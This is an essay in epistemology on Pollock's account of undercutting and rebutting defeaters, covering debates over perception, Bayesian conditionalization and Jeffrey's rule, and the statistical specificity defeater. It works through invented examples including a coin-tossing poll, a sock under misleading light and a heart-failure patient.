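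McGrath thinks Pollock was right about inference. Suppose a shopper reads in a catalogue that a vase is red, infers that it is red, and then learns that the printer mixed up the descriptions. She should no longer make the inference, even if she never thinks about her own beliefs. One possible explanation is that inferring a conclusion from a premise involves taking the premise to support it, and she now has reason not to do so. This condition on inference is controversial. If "taking" is a kind of belief, it presumably needs its own justification, which threatens an infinite regress. So McGrath also gives a simpler explanation, that it is inappropriate to draw an inference when one has reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion.

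He adds that the shopper's belief would still be unjustified if she relied on the catalogue while sincerely believing that she relied on something better. McGrath thinks a similar mistake about her own reasons excuses the taster because the two have different kinds of reasons. The shopper believes her premise, so her doubt concerns a step between two things she believes. The taster's reason is an experience, and she may have no beliefs about it. From what she has heard, she can conclude only that if she relies on smell, her belief is probably unreliable. This gives her no reason to change her mind unless she also thinks that she relies on smell.

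If that is right, and if seeing that something is red involves no inference, as many philosophers think, then the red lamp could defeat the belief that the vase is red only with the help of a thought about the observer's own mind. McGrath finds this plausible for hallucinations and other faults in the observer, but not for lamps, or for fake eggplants that look just like real ones. With the lamp, it seems enough to say that the vase looks red but could easily be some other color. He therefore suggests that such beliefs are inferences from how a thing looks, where its look is a fact about the thing and not about anyone's mind. For similar reasons, he thinks that believing what someone says is an inference from the fact that she said it. He acknowledges the worry that people may not go through any reasoning when they recognize an eggplant, but does not try to answer it.

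Comesaña, in *Empirical Justification and Defeasibility*, accepts the consequence that McGrath wants to avoid, and denies that experience has undercutting defeaters of Pollock's kind. He imagines someone who knows that there is a beetle in a box but has forgotten whether she saw it or touched it. If she gets reason to believe that she did not see it, she can conclude that she touched it. Similarly, he argues, news of red lights is irrelevant to a person who has no idea that she learned the color of the wall by sight. The beetle example is convincing partly because touch is another possible source of her belief. It is hard to imagine an adult looking at a red wall without knowing that she is using her eyes. Comesaña agrees that people normally know this and that the news then defeats their belief, but he disagrees with Pollock about why.

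Comesaña also points out that infants and animals have rational beliefs about what they see, though they lack the concept of seeing. On Sturgeon's account, it seems that nothing could undercut those beliefs. Giacomo Melis accepts this result. In *Understanding Undermining Defeat* (2014), he developed some points made by Sturgeon and Albert Casullo, and argued that underminers, his word for undercutters, require some thought about how one formed a belief, whereas rebutters do not. In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann considers and rejects a further argument from undercutters, which concludes that a creature needs the concept of belief to respond to reasons at all.

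Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, makes the requirement less demanding than it sounds. An underminer needs a commitment, but the person may never have thought about it, as long as she would accept it on reflection. Someone who reads the time from her watch is committed in this way to the watch being reliable. The commitment can be about a process instead of a source. If a logician tells a good mathematician that there is a mistake in her proof, the mathematician has reason to doubt her work on that proof but not her ability to prove theorems.

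Melis thinks that two justifications are involved when someone is wrong about the source of her belief. On this view, the news about smell defeats the justification that smell actually gives the milk taster, in a sense of "justification" that doesn't depend on what she is aware of, but it doesn't defeat the justification she thinks she gets from taste. This explains why people might disagree about the case, but it doesn't settle whether the taster should go on believing that the milk is fine.

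Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, defends Pollock and denies that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways. His central argument, which McGrath quotes, involves a person who has one source supporting P and another supporting not-P to exactly the same degree. Sturgeon thinks rebutters work on their own, so he has to say that the second source can defeat her belief even if she doesn't believe that the degrees are equal. Casullo sees no reason to treat undercutters differently.

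McGrath agrees that the answer is no for rebutters. Young children and animals can have conflicting evidence without any beliefs about how strong it is. And if weighing evidence required beliefs about its strength, using a single piece of evidence would presumably require them too. The milk taster is the best reason anyone has given for treating undercutters differently, but only where the original reason is an experience. Most people who consider her case agree that she may keep her belief. If they are right, a reason to doubt the link between an experience and a conclusion does not always defeat the conclusion. The case does not show this for inferences from premises, and it cannot settle whether perception is itself a kind of inference.

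### A presupposition without evidence

Sturgeon also argues that something can undercut a belief without meeting Pollock's condition. A woman with her eyes closed wants to know whether there is a red thing in front of her. She assumes, for no reason, that things could look the way they are about to look without being that way. She opens her eyes, something looks red, and she concludes that it is red. Sturgeon thinks she should not have concluded this. But Pollock's definition requires a reason to deny the link between appearance and reality, and she has none.

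Casullo replies that a belief needs justification before it can defeat anything, and McGrath finds his criticism of the example convincing. Tiozzo (2025), in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, illustrates the danger of letting unjustified beliefs defeat justified ones. A man decides from his tea leaves that his head is made of glass and, for no good reason, that all evidence to the contrary is untrustworthy. If unjustified beliefs could defeat that evidence, nothing could count against his belief about his head. Graham and Lyons object instead that it is arbitrary to say an unjustified doubt defeats a belief it conflicts with, because a person can restore consistency by dropping either one.

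Tiozzo nevertheless defends such defeaters by distinguishing substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to one's reasons, from structural rationality, which is having beliefs that fit together. Suppose Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but does not believe that he can fly. He seems to make two separate mistakes. His evidence does not support the belief that he is Superman, and his beliefs do not cohere. The man with the glass head may have coherent beliefs, but the evidence still counts against them. In *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024), Tiozzo had already used this distinction to argue that there are two kinds of undercutter, and that whether one needs a belief about one's sources depends on which kind of rationality is at stake.

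This describes the woman who opens her eyes well. Her experience supports her conclusion, but the conclusion does not fit with what she presupposes. Tiozzo's answer to Graham and Lyons is less successful. He says that an unjustified doubt takes effect as soon as it arises, so it is a real defeater even if the person drops it a moment later. But if the fault is only a lack of fit, it lies as much with the doubt as with the belief. It seems better to say that she should not hold both than that one defeats the other. If so, the example gives Pollock no reason to change his definition.

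### Keeping knowledge against the evidence

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that misleading evidence of this kind has to destroy knowledge. In *Unreasonable knowledge* (2010), she addresses externalists, who think that knowledge depends on how a belief is actually connected to the truth, not on what the believer can tell about that connection.

Suppose a taster knows that she judges milk by smell. Her nose is excellent, the milk is fresh, and she could not easily have been wrong. Then someone tells her, falsely, that she is hallucinating, and she stubbornly keeps believing that the milk is fresh. Her nose and the milk have not changed, and her belief still rests on the same smell. If that connection was good enough for knowledge before the warning, it is hard to see why it is not good enough now. Externalists could add a rule that knowledge requires the absence of defeaters, but they would need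 a reason for it from within their own theory. Lasonen-Aarnio proposes instead that the taster still knows the milk is fresh but is unreasonable. People who ignore warnings about their senses will often end up with false beliefs, and she is following the same bad policy, although this time it does no harm.

One reply is that the taster's method has changed from relying on smell to relying on smell while dismissing a warning. The new method is unreliable, because someone using it would keep her belief even if the warning were true. Lasonen-Aarnio can answer that the belief still comes from smell and that dismissing the warning is not part of how the taster knows. The dispute then depends on how finely to distinguish methods, and externalists have no agreed way to decide that.

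Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, replies that doubts about perception cause a person to shift from unreflective perceptual judgment to conscious reasoning. A taster who starts to wonder whether she can trust her nose switches from simply smelling that the milk is fine to working out whether it is fine from what she believes about her nose. With false information about her nose, she cannot reach knowledge that way. This explains how knowledge can disappear even when nothing was wrong with its original basis. The explanation does not apply to someone so stubborn that she never reconsiders, and Lasonen-Aarnio may be right about her.

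Even then, Pollock's definitions would still hold, because they are about justification, and Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that the stubborn taster is unreasonable. Her later work challenges defeat more directly. In *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, Conee credits her with a powerful argument that higher-order evidence has a limited capacity to defeat justification. He replies that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument, though two other problems she raises threaten those theories too.

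Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, thinks we can explain what is wrong with stubbornness without appealing to defeat. On his view, evidence that we may have made a mistake creates a duty to check, and it is not rational to keep the belief in the meantime, so the taster should ask someone else to smell the milk.

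## A poll answered by tossing coins

A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote in the next election, and 87% say they will vote Republican. She concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the respondents decided what to say by tossing coins. Sturgeon, who adapts the case from Pollock and Cruz, treats the news as a plain undercutter, because it isn't evidence either way about how Texans will vote.

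Unlike the milk taster, the pollster reasons from a premise she believes, so the question of which sense she relied on doesn't arise. The poll is therefore a good test of whether probability theory alone can explain defeat. Many Bayesians hold that evidence is a reason for a conclusion if it raises the conclusion's probability. A defeater would then be more evidence, and its effect would follow from the same mathematics. If that works, we don't need a separate theory of reasons and defeaters.

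### The poll in numbers

Sturgeon calls the poll result T, the generalization about Texan voters G, and the news about the coins U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pollster gives G a probability of 0.2 before the poll. She thinks a result like T has probability 0.9 if G is true and 0.05 if it is false, which allows for a badly drawn sample. After the poll, the probability of G is

P(G|T) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

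If the respondents tossed coins, T has the same probability q whether or not G is true. Suppose also that the tossing by itself says nothing about how Texans will vote. Then q cancels out, and G returns to its starting value:

P(G|T and U) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8q) = 0.2.

Suppose that instead of hearing about coins, she reads a larger and better poll that puts the Republican vote at 55%. She thinks such a result has probability 0.01 if G is true and 0.5 if G is false, regardless of what her own poll found. The new poll is a rebutter, and it lowers the probability of G below its starting value.

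| What the pollster has learned | Probability of G |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| Her own poll result | 0.82 |
| The coin tossing, but not the result | 0.20 |
| Her own poll result and the coin tossing | 0.20 |
| The larger poll only | 0.005 |
| Her own poll result and the larger poll | 0.08 |

Undercutting and rebutting defeaters can leave her with the same final probability. Her own poll result is 18 times as probable if G is true as if it is false. A smaller rival poll, with a result 18 times as probable if G is false as if it is true, would exactly cancel hers and bring G back to 0.2, just as the news about the coins does. She can tell the two defeaters apart by considering each without the original poll. The news about the coins alone would leave G at 0.2, but the rival poll alone would lower it to about 0.014.

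### 870 heads

The coin story is hard to believe as Sturgeon tells it. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 500 and the standard deviation is √250, or about 15.8. A count of 870 heads is more than 23 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of getting at least that many is less than 1 in 10¹³⁰. Even if the pollster's informant is wrong only once in a million times, a mistake is far more probable than that many heads.

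So a Bayesian pollster who knew T would not accept U. She would think the informant was wrong or the coins were loaded. If the informant was wrong, G stays near 0.82, and if the coins were loaded, the poll is still no evidence about voters. Pollock's theory can support the same conclusion, because the poll result is itself a strong reason to deny that the respondents tossed fair coins.

The example can easily be repaired by having the respondents spin a wheel with "Republican" on 87 of its 100 segments, or by having them toss fair coins and changing the result to 51%. The tossing is also not quite neutral about G, because people who toss a coin over how to answer may well be undecided, and that is slight evidence against a Republican landslide. Real undercutters probably often provide a little rebutting evidence too.

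### Definitions in terms of probability

The numbers suggest a pair of definitions. Let E be the original evidence, H the conclusion and D the new information.

- D rebuts H if D by itself makes H less probable.
- D undercuts E's support for H if E supports H less strongly once D is given than it did before.

Under these definitions, one fact can both rebut and undercut, as the dealer's lamp does if he lights it only over white vases. Undercutting can also come in degrees, as Graham and Lyons wanted. If only some respondents tossed coins, T might be three times as probable given G as given not-G, instead of 18 times. The probability of G would then fall from 0.82 to about 0.43.

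The second definition needs a measure of support, and the obvious measures give different results. The smaller rival poll should count as a pure rebutter, since it gives no reason to doubt how the pollster chose or questioned her sample. One measure of support is the amount by which E raises the probability of H. The original poll raises the probability of G by 0.62 without the rival poll but by only 0.19 with it, so this measure makes the rival poll an undercutter too. Another measure is the factor by which E multiplies the probability of H. This factor rises from about 4 to nearly 15, as though the rival poll had strengthened the original one. A third measure is the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. This ratio is 18 with or without the rival poll, which is the right result, and the coin tossing reduces it to 1. Anyone who uses the definition therefore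 has good reason to choose the third measure.

Probability also helps with Sturgeon's puzzle about how undercutters work. The puzzle arises because someone could rationally believe both G and the claim that U supports, which is that the poll's result is not due to how Texans will vote. The best answer Sturgeon can find on Pollock's behalf is that nobody could rationally hold both beliefs on the basis of T and U alone. That seems true, but it nearly restates what needs explaining. The Bayesian explanation goes further, because given U, the poll would have been just as likely to come out this way if G were false.

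### The light on the stairs

Chandler, in *Defeat Reconsidered* (2013), found an apparently unnoticed consequence of Pollock's definition of a defeater. Suppose E and D are each a reason to believe H. Then D defeats E's support for H if and only if E defeats D's, because in both cases Pollock's test is whether E and D together are a reason to believe H.

The blog post *An analysis of the traditional account of defeater* (2023) describes Chandler's counterexample to Pollock's definition of a defeater. A switch outside Sam's flat turns on the staircase light, so someone who learns that Sam has flipped it has reason to believe that the light is on. She then learns that there is a power cut, and that a backup system turns on the light whenever the main supply fails. This news defeats her first reason, because the position of the switch no longer matters. But the news is also a reason to believe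 that the light is on, and the position of the switch does not defeat that reason. Pollock's definition does not allow this asymmetry, because it implies that the two facts defeat each other unless together they are a reason to believe that the light is on, in which case neither defeats the other.

Chandler proposes instead that D defeats E's support for H if and only if D is a reason not to believe that E is a reason to believe H. News of the power cut is a reason not to believe that the switch's position is evidence about the light, but the switch's position is no reason to doubt what the backup system does. The proposal works only if "reason" means a reason in the present circumstances. In Pollock's usage, a defeasible reason is still a reason after it has been defeated, so the power cut would be no reason to deny that the switch's position is a reason.

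According to the post, Tommaso Piazza replies that a power cut is not a good reason to believe that a light is on, and that in better examples the defeat is mutual. The post answers that the backup system is part of the new information, not background knowledge, which seems right. Piazza may still be right that the example depends on combining a fact that defeats with another that supports.

Chandler's definition and the probabilistic one give different results for the same staircase. Suppose the probability that the light is on is 0.5 before the observer has any evidence, 0.95 if Sam has flipped the switch, and 0.99 if the backup is running, whatever the switch's position. Once the observer knows the backup is running, learning about the switch doesn't change the probability, so the backup completely undercuts the switch. But news of the backup raises the probability by 0.49 if she hasn't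 heard about the switch and by only 0.04 if she has. The other two measures fall as well. By the probabilistic definition, the switch therefore partly undercuts the news about the backup. That is wrong, because flipping the switch doesn't make the backup less effective, and knowing about the flip only leaves the observer with less to learn.

This is a general difficulty. Suppose the pollster reads a newspaper report of her result and then opens the data file that the reporter used. Given the file, the report adds nothing to the case for G, just as the switch adds nothing once the backup is running, but nobody would say that the file had defeated the report. In both cases, the new information supports the conclusion and leaves the old information with nothing to add, and we could choose numbers that make the probabilities in the definition the same. But the causal relations differ. The power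 cut breaks the connection between the switch and the light, while the report still depends on the data in the file. A definition that distinguishes defeat from redundancy therefore has to take account of what causes what.

### A sock that looks red

The news about the coins can undercut the poll because T is something the pollster can state and become certain of. A Bayesian then updates by conditionalization, so her new probability for any claim is her old probability for it given T. G and U start out independent, but conditionalizing on T makes them dependent, and learning U would then lower the probability of G from 0.82 to 0.2.

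A glance at a sock may give someone no such statement to conditionalize on. It may simply make her more confident that the sock is red. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for changes like this. Let C be the claim that the sock is red, P₀ her probabilities before she looks and P₁ her probabilities afterwards. If looking directly changes only the probability of C, then for any other claim A,

P₁(A) = P₁(C) × P₀(A|C) + P₁(~C) × P₀(A|~C).

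Probabilities given C, or given ~C, stay as they were, a property called rigidity. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism* (2009), uses it to argue that Jeffrey's rule leaves no room for undercutting. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, illustrates the problem with a woman called Sophia, who gives C a probability of 0.1 before looking and 0.9 afterwards. She then becomes certain of L, the claim that the lighting makes all socks look red. It seems that the probability of C should fall back to 0.1. The argument that it cannot takes four steps:

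1. Before she looks, the lighting and the color of the sock are independent, so P₀(L|C) = P₀(L|~C) = P₀(L).
2. By rigidity, P₁(L|C) and P₁(L|~C) also equal P₀(L).
3. By Jeffrey's rule, P₁(L) = 0.9 × P₀(L) + 0.1 × P₀(L) = P₀(L). So P₁(L|C) = P₁(L), and L and C are still independent.
4. Independence runs both ways, so P₁(C|L) = P₁(C) = 0.9. When Sophia learns about the lighting, she stays just as confident that the sock is red.

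The example has 8,000 equally likely possibilities, and the lighting is misleading in 100 of them. A red sock always looks red, and a sock of another color looks red only in misleading light. The middle row of the table follows Jeffrey's rule, and the last row shows the result if Sophia instead conditionalizes on "the sock looks red".

| | Misleading light, red sock | Misleading light, other sock | Ordinary light, red sock | Ordinary light, other sock |
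|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 10 | 90 | 790 | 7,110 |
| After Jeffrey's rule | 90 | 10 | 7,110 | 790 |
| After conditionalizing on "the sock looks red" | 10 | 90 | 790 | 0 |

Jeffrey's rule multiplies every red-sock possibility by nine and divides every other possibility by nine, whatever the light is. Under the misleading light, 90 of the 100 remaining possibilities then have a red sock. In the last row, the probability of C is 800/890, again about 0.9, but learning L brings it back to 10/100. Looking also raises the probability of L from about 0.01 to 0.11, because misleading light is one explanation of why the sock looks red.

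Many philosophers want background assumptions to affect what an experience supports, and want the order of the evidence not to matter. Weisberg argues that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can meet both demands. If Sophia knew about the lighting before she looked, looking should leave C at 0.1. If she looks first, Jeffrey's rule leaves C at 0.9 even after she hears about the lighting.

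Huber answers that the mistake is to expect C to fall back to 0.1. Applying Jeffrey's rule to C alone assumes that looking has no other direct effect on Sophia's opinions. This treats her as if she had no idea whether her new confidence came from vision, testimony or clairvoyance, so news about the lighting should not change it. If she has some idea that she saw the sock, one must instead apply the rule to the four combinations of color and lighting. Her experience can then make color and lighting depend on each other. Brian Miller similarly replies that conditionalization is only part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, which retells Weisberg's argument with a green tablecloth, also objects that Weisberg relies on an unjustified premise.

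In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow concedes more to Weisberg and offers a new rule. What an experience teaches someone can depend on which theory of her circumstances is true. If the light is ordinary, Sophia learns that the sock is red. Otherwise she learns nothing. In the simplest version of the rule, she keeps her old probability for each theory and conditionalizes separately under each one. With the numbers above, all 7,900 possibilities with ordinary light then have a red sock, and the 100 with misleading light stay as they were. C rises to about 0.99, and falls to 0.1 if she learns L. This version never lets an experience change how probable the theories are, so Gallow adds a term for how far the evidence supports each of them. He presents the result as a generalization of Jeffrey's rule, but Huber shows that it amounts to applying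 Jeffrey's rule to a finer set of possibilities.

Huber seems right that Weisberg has not refuted Jeffrey's rule. But the rule takes as its input how Sophia's confidence in the lighting should depend on the sock's color after she looks, which is exactly what a theory of undercutting is supposed to explain. Huber accepts that experience, not the rule, must settle that dependence. His position is also close to Sturgeon's, since the lighting matters to Sophia only if she has some view about where her confidence came from. It therefore has the same trouble with infants and animals.

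Another limitation of conditionalization is that someone who conditionalizes on T becomes certain of T, and further conditionalizing can never make her less certain. If the pollster later finds that a clerk typed 87 instead of 47, she cannot use the usual formula for conditional probability to lower the probability of T, because she would have to divide by zero. Rescorla argues that she can use the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's more general definition, which also covers evidence of probability zero.

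### Pollock's dispute with the Bayesians

Pollock thought that probabilities are essential to how people reason about the world, but he rejected the idea that a degree of justification is itself a probability. His main objection concerned deduction from several uncertain premises. Suppose someone has 100 independent beliefs, each with probability 0.99, and infers that all of them are true. The inference is deductively valid, but the probability of the conclusion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If justification were probability, a person could reason validly from excellent premises to a conclusion that is probably false. She could therefore never reason "blindly", drawing valid conclusions without recalculating their probabilities. Pollock's weakest-link principle avoids this result.

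Fitelson (2010), in *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, replies that Bayesians can explain why such reasoning is usually safe. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability. In the logician Ernest Adams's sense, an argument is probabilistically valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Every deductively valid argument is valid in this sense. If "P" and "P materially implies Q" each have a probability above 0.99, then Q has a probability above 0.98. Fitelson suggests, for the sake of argument, that a belief is highly justified if its probability is above 0.99 and justified if it is above 0.98. Anyone who infers Q from these two premises when both are highly justified can then be sure that the conclusion is justified without calculating its probability.

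This works for one short step. The conclusion may no longer be highly justified, so the guarantee does not extend to a second step that uses it. If 100 premises each have probability 0.99, their uncertainties add up to 1, and Adams's result guarantees nothing. But a guarantee may not be desirable there. A pollster who makes 100 independent forecasts, each with that probability, should expect about one to be wrong, and she would be foolish to bet heavily that all 100 are right. The weakest-link principle, taken alone, makes the conclusion that all 100 are right look as secure as any single forecast, so the Bayesian answer seems better than Pollock's here.

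Pollock also had a practical objection. A person's probabilities must cover every combination of true and false, and n propositions have 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 propositions, far fewer than anybody believes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Fitelson's article does not discuss this objection. The usual Bayesian response is to assume that most propositions bear directly on only a few others. If each of the 300 depends directly on at most three others, 2,400 numbers are enough. But somebody has to justify those assumptions, and the example of Sophia's sock shows how an assumption of independence can make an undercutter disappear.

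Pollock also objected that Bayesians must give every necessary truth a probability of 1, though people are often not justified in believing one. Fitelson thinks the mathematics requires certainty only about the tautologies of some simple formal language. Daniel Garber showed in 1983 how a Bayesian can treat "A entails B" as a separate statement in such a language and give it a probability below 1. Fitelson admits that Pollock still has a point, since people are sometimes not justified in believing even simple tautologies. Other Bayesian sympathizers have tried to absorb Pollock's ideas. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* reconstructs his reasons and defeaters, including his puzzles about collective defeat, within standard probability theory.

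Fitelson then turns to Pollock's own theory. Jim is a 35-year-old American who has tested positive for a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 such men. The test is wrong once in 1,000 times, whether or not the person has the disease. Out of ten million such men, 999 of the 1,000 with the disease test positive, and so do 9,999 of those without it. About 91% of the men who test positive are therefore healthy. By the statistical syllogism, Jim's positive result is a strong defeasible reason to believe that he does not have the disease. That sounds wrong to Fitelson, because the result has made the disease far more probable. Bayesians can distinguish evidence that leaves a claim probable from evidence that makes it more probable, and many hold that evidence which lowers a claim's probability is never a reason to believe it. Fitelson sees no obvious way for Pollock to explain the case.

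Pollock's specificity rule explains how the positive test weakens the case for believing that Jim is healthy. Before the test, the best statistic about Jim was that 99.99% of men like him are healthy. The positive result puts him in a narrower class, where the figure is 91%, and this is a specificity defeater for the stronger inference. It is still odd to call the positive result a reason to believe that he is healthy, but less odd to say that he is probably healthy because most men who test positive for such a rare disease are. Whether a Bayesian who conditions on everything she knows needs the specificity rule depends on which statistics she has.

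## A patient with heart failure and the wording of the specificity defeater

Ruth is about to have an operation from which 90% of patients recover, so her surgeon expects her to recover. Then the surgeon reads in Ruth's chart that she has heart failure. Only 40% of patients with heart failure recover from this operation, so the 90% figure is no longer a good reason to expect Ruth to recover.

The figures are invented. Suppose they come from the records of 1,000 patients and that the rates match the general probabilities. Some of the groups overlap.

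| Patients who had the operation | Number | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Without heart failure | 900 | 860 | about 96% |
| With heart failure | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| With heart failure and a new heart valve | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| With kidney disease | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| With diabetes | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Under fifty | 300 | 291 | 97% |

### The statistical syllogism

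The surgeon's first inference is a statistical syllogism, which Pollock (2007) states with all its conditions in *Probable Probabilities*. If r is greater than 0.5 and F is projectible with respect to G, then the premises that c is a G and that prob(F/G) ≥ r give a defeasible reason to believe that c is an F. The reason is stronger when r is higher. Here, c is Ruth, G is having the operation, F is recovering from it, and r is 0.9.

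The projectibility condition excludes artificial properties, such as belonging to Hempel's class P*. The rate r must be greater than 0.5 because a rate of exactly 50% would be an equally good reason to expect that Ruth will recover and that she won't. A rate of 51% already gives a reason to expect recovery, but a very weak one, and the rule doesn't specify how strong a reason must be before the surgeon should believe its conclusion.

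The rule also doesn't specify how fast strength increases with r. It implies only that a rate of 90% gives a stronger reason than a rate of 60%. We can call these a 0.9 reason and a 0.6 reason. The surgeon doesn't need an exact rate, because the premise is that prob(F/G) is at least r. If all she knows is that at least 80% of patients recover, she has a 0.8 reason.

Pollock thinks people reason like this constantly. Someone reads in the newspaper that the President is visiting Guatemala, and believes it. She thinks reports of this kind, in newspapers of this kind, tend to be true, though she doesn't think everything in newspapers is.

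Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox leads Pollock, in *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), to reject the simpler rule that we should believe whatever is probable enough. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. Anyone who followed the rule would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. The contradiction doesn't arise if a high probability is only a defeasible reason for belief. For any ticket, the reasons for thinking that all the others will lose are together a reason for thinking that it will win, so the conclusions about individual tickets collectively defeat one another.

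### The defeater

Pollock's name for a specificity defeater is "subproperty defeater". In the 2007 version, if H is projectible, the following information is an undercutting defeater for the inference from "c is a G" to "c is an F":

c is an H, and prob(F/G&H) < prob(F/G).

In Ruth's case, H is the property of having heart failure. The surgeon has the defeater if she knows that Ruth has heart failure and that patients with heart failure recover from this operation less often than patients in general.

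The comparison is between everyone who has the operation and those who have both the operation and heart failure. The outcomes of people with heart failure in general are a different statistic, which may be misleading. If this operation relieved strain on the heart, patients with heart failure might benefit from it more than anyone else. Pollock points out that, given prob(F/G) and prob(F/H), prob(F/G&H) could still be anything from 0 to 1.

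The comparison doesn't require any figures. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Pollock 1986) gives the example of someone who reads a theorem in chapter 5 of a topology textbook by an eminent topologist. She has a strong reason to believe it, since nearly all such theorems are true. Then she reads in a review that a subtle error early in chapter 5 affects many of the later theorems. She may not know what proportion of the theorems in such a chapter are true, but she knows that it is much lower than for such books in general, and this is enough to defeat her reason for believing the theorem.

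Even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough for defeat. If 89.9% of patients with some condition recovered, that would defeat an inference from the overall rate of 90%. Pollock admits that this may seem unreasonable, but answers that the surgeon can still expect the patient to recover. She must now infer this from the 89.9% figure, which is almost as good a reason. This partly answers Graham and Lyons, who objected that a faintly pink lamp weakens a reason without destroying it. The defeater completely blocks one inference, but a slightly weaker one can take its place. The answer works only where there is a second statistic to reason from, and there may be none for the lamp.

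### Why the defeater has to undercut

If 40% of patients with heart failure recover, 60% don't, and by the statistical syllogism that is a reason to expect that Ruth won't recover. It might then seem that her heart failure is an ordinary rebutter and that the surgeon doesn't need a special defeater.

But this would be a 0.6 reason against recovery, and the surgeon has a 0.9 reason for it. Pollock says in *Self-Defeating Arguments* (1991) that when one of two opposed reasons is significantly stronger, we should believe its conclusion. The surgeon would therefore still expect Ruth to recover after reading the chart.

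Pollock's later view, that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion can still weaken it, doesn't give the right result for Ruth either. Suppose, for illustration, that a reason's strength is its probability minus 0.5, and that we subtract the weaker reason's strength from the stronger one's. That leaves 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, the strength of a reason based on a rate of 80%. The surgeon would be a little less confident, but would still expect Ruth to recover.

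The mistake is to treat the two rates as independent pieces of evidence. The overall rate is an average that already includes the patients with heart failure:

0.9 × 860/900 + 0.1 × 40/100 = 0.86 + 0.04 = 0.90.

The 90% figure is high because nine in ten patients don't have heart failure and almost all of those recover. Once the surgeon knows that Ruth has heart failure, their recoveries are no longer a reason to expect hers. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't count against the 40% figure at all.

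This table compares the two views for four possible recovery rates in the narrower class. The middle column assumes, as in Pollock's 1991 paper, that a significantly stronger reason simply defeats the weaker one.

| Recovery rate in the narrower class | What the surgeon should expect if the rate can only rebut | What she should expect if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Perhaps nothing, because a 0.95 reason against recovery nearly ties with a 0.9 reason for it | No recovery, on a 0.95 reason |
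| 40% | Recovery, on a 0.9 reason | No recovery, but only on a 0.6 reason |
| 50% | Recovery, on a 0.9 reason | Nothing |
| 70% | Recovery, on a 0.9 reason | Recovery, on a 0.7 reason |

The middle column is wrong in every row. Even when 19 out of 20 patients like Ruth do not recover, the surgeon might have to suspend judgment.

The last two rows are the clearest cases because the narrower statistic doesn't rebut anything. Half the patients with kidney disease recover, and a rate of 50% is no reason to expect either outcome. But a surgeon who learns that her patient has kidney disease should still stop relying on the 90% figure. The rate for patients with diabetes is itself a reason to expect recovery, so it can't be a rebutter, yet a surgeon who learns about the diabetes should become less confident that her patient will recover.

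Pollock's 1986 paper contains a case where the narrower probability is exactly one half. A gambler knows that the probability of a fair coin landing heads six times in a row is 1/64. He therefore has a strong reason to believe that six tosses will include at least one tail. The first five tosses land heads, and he commits the gambler's fallacy by concluding that the sixth will be tails. Given that the first five are heads, the probability of at least one tail in the series is 1/2, lower than 63/64, so he has a specificity defeater for his inference. He has no rebutter, because the coin is as likely to land tails as heads.

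Pollock argues in *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990) that the negation of a projectible property need not be projectible, which is another reason not to rely on rebutters. If "doesn't recover" is not projectible, the statistical syllogism gives the surgeon no reason to expect that Ruth won't recover, no matter how few patients with heart failure do, but her heart failure can still undercut the surgeon's reason to expect that she will.

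This kind of defeat works in only one direction. To undercut an inference from the rate for patients with heart failure, the surgeon would need a further fact about Ruth that makes the inference's conclusion less probable among those patients. Her having had the operation is not a further fact, because all of those patients have had it.

### A new valve

Suppose the surgeon now learns that Ruth had a new heart valve fitted last year. Of the patients with both heart failure and a new valve, 85% recover. There are three inferences to consider:

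- From the overall rate of 90%, the surgeon inferred that Ruth would recover. The heart failure still blocks this inference, since Ruth still has it and patients with heart failure still do worse than average.
- From the rate for patients with heart failure, the surgeon had a 0.6 reason to expect that Ruth would not recover. The valve blocks this inference, because the proportion who don't recover is 60% among patients with heart failure but only 15% among those who also have a new valve.
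- From the rate for patients with heart failure and a new valve, she can infer that Ruth will recover. Nothing she knows blocks this inference.

The surgeon is back to her original prediction, but she now has a 0.85 reason for it, from a different premise. Pollock notes in a remark about his rule that one may still draw the same conclusion from the narrower class, though less strongly, if the probability there is high enough.

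The new valve differs from the swan case because it doesn't remove the heart failure. When Simon discredited Herbert, the original argument recovered its full force, because nothing else counted against it. The surgeon would be in that position if the chart turned out to be another patient's. She would no longer have any reason to think that Ruth has heart failure, and could rely on the 90% figure again.

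The difference matters if the surgeon later finds that the note about the valve was a clerical error. She should then go back to the 40% figure. If she had treated the valve as canceling out the heart failure and restoring her first inference, she might keep using the overall rate.

### "Lower than" and "different from"

Another patient, Omar, is under fifty and has none of the conditions in the table. Of the patients under fifty, 97% recover. Pollock's defeater requires the probability in the narrower class to be lower, so Omar's age doesn't defeat the inference from the overall rate of 90%. The surgeon has two reasons to expect him to recover, one from the 90% rate and one from the 97% rate. If the probability only had to be different, his age would defeat the first reason and leave only the second.

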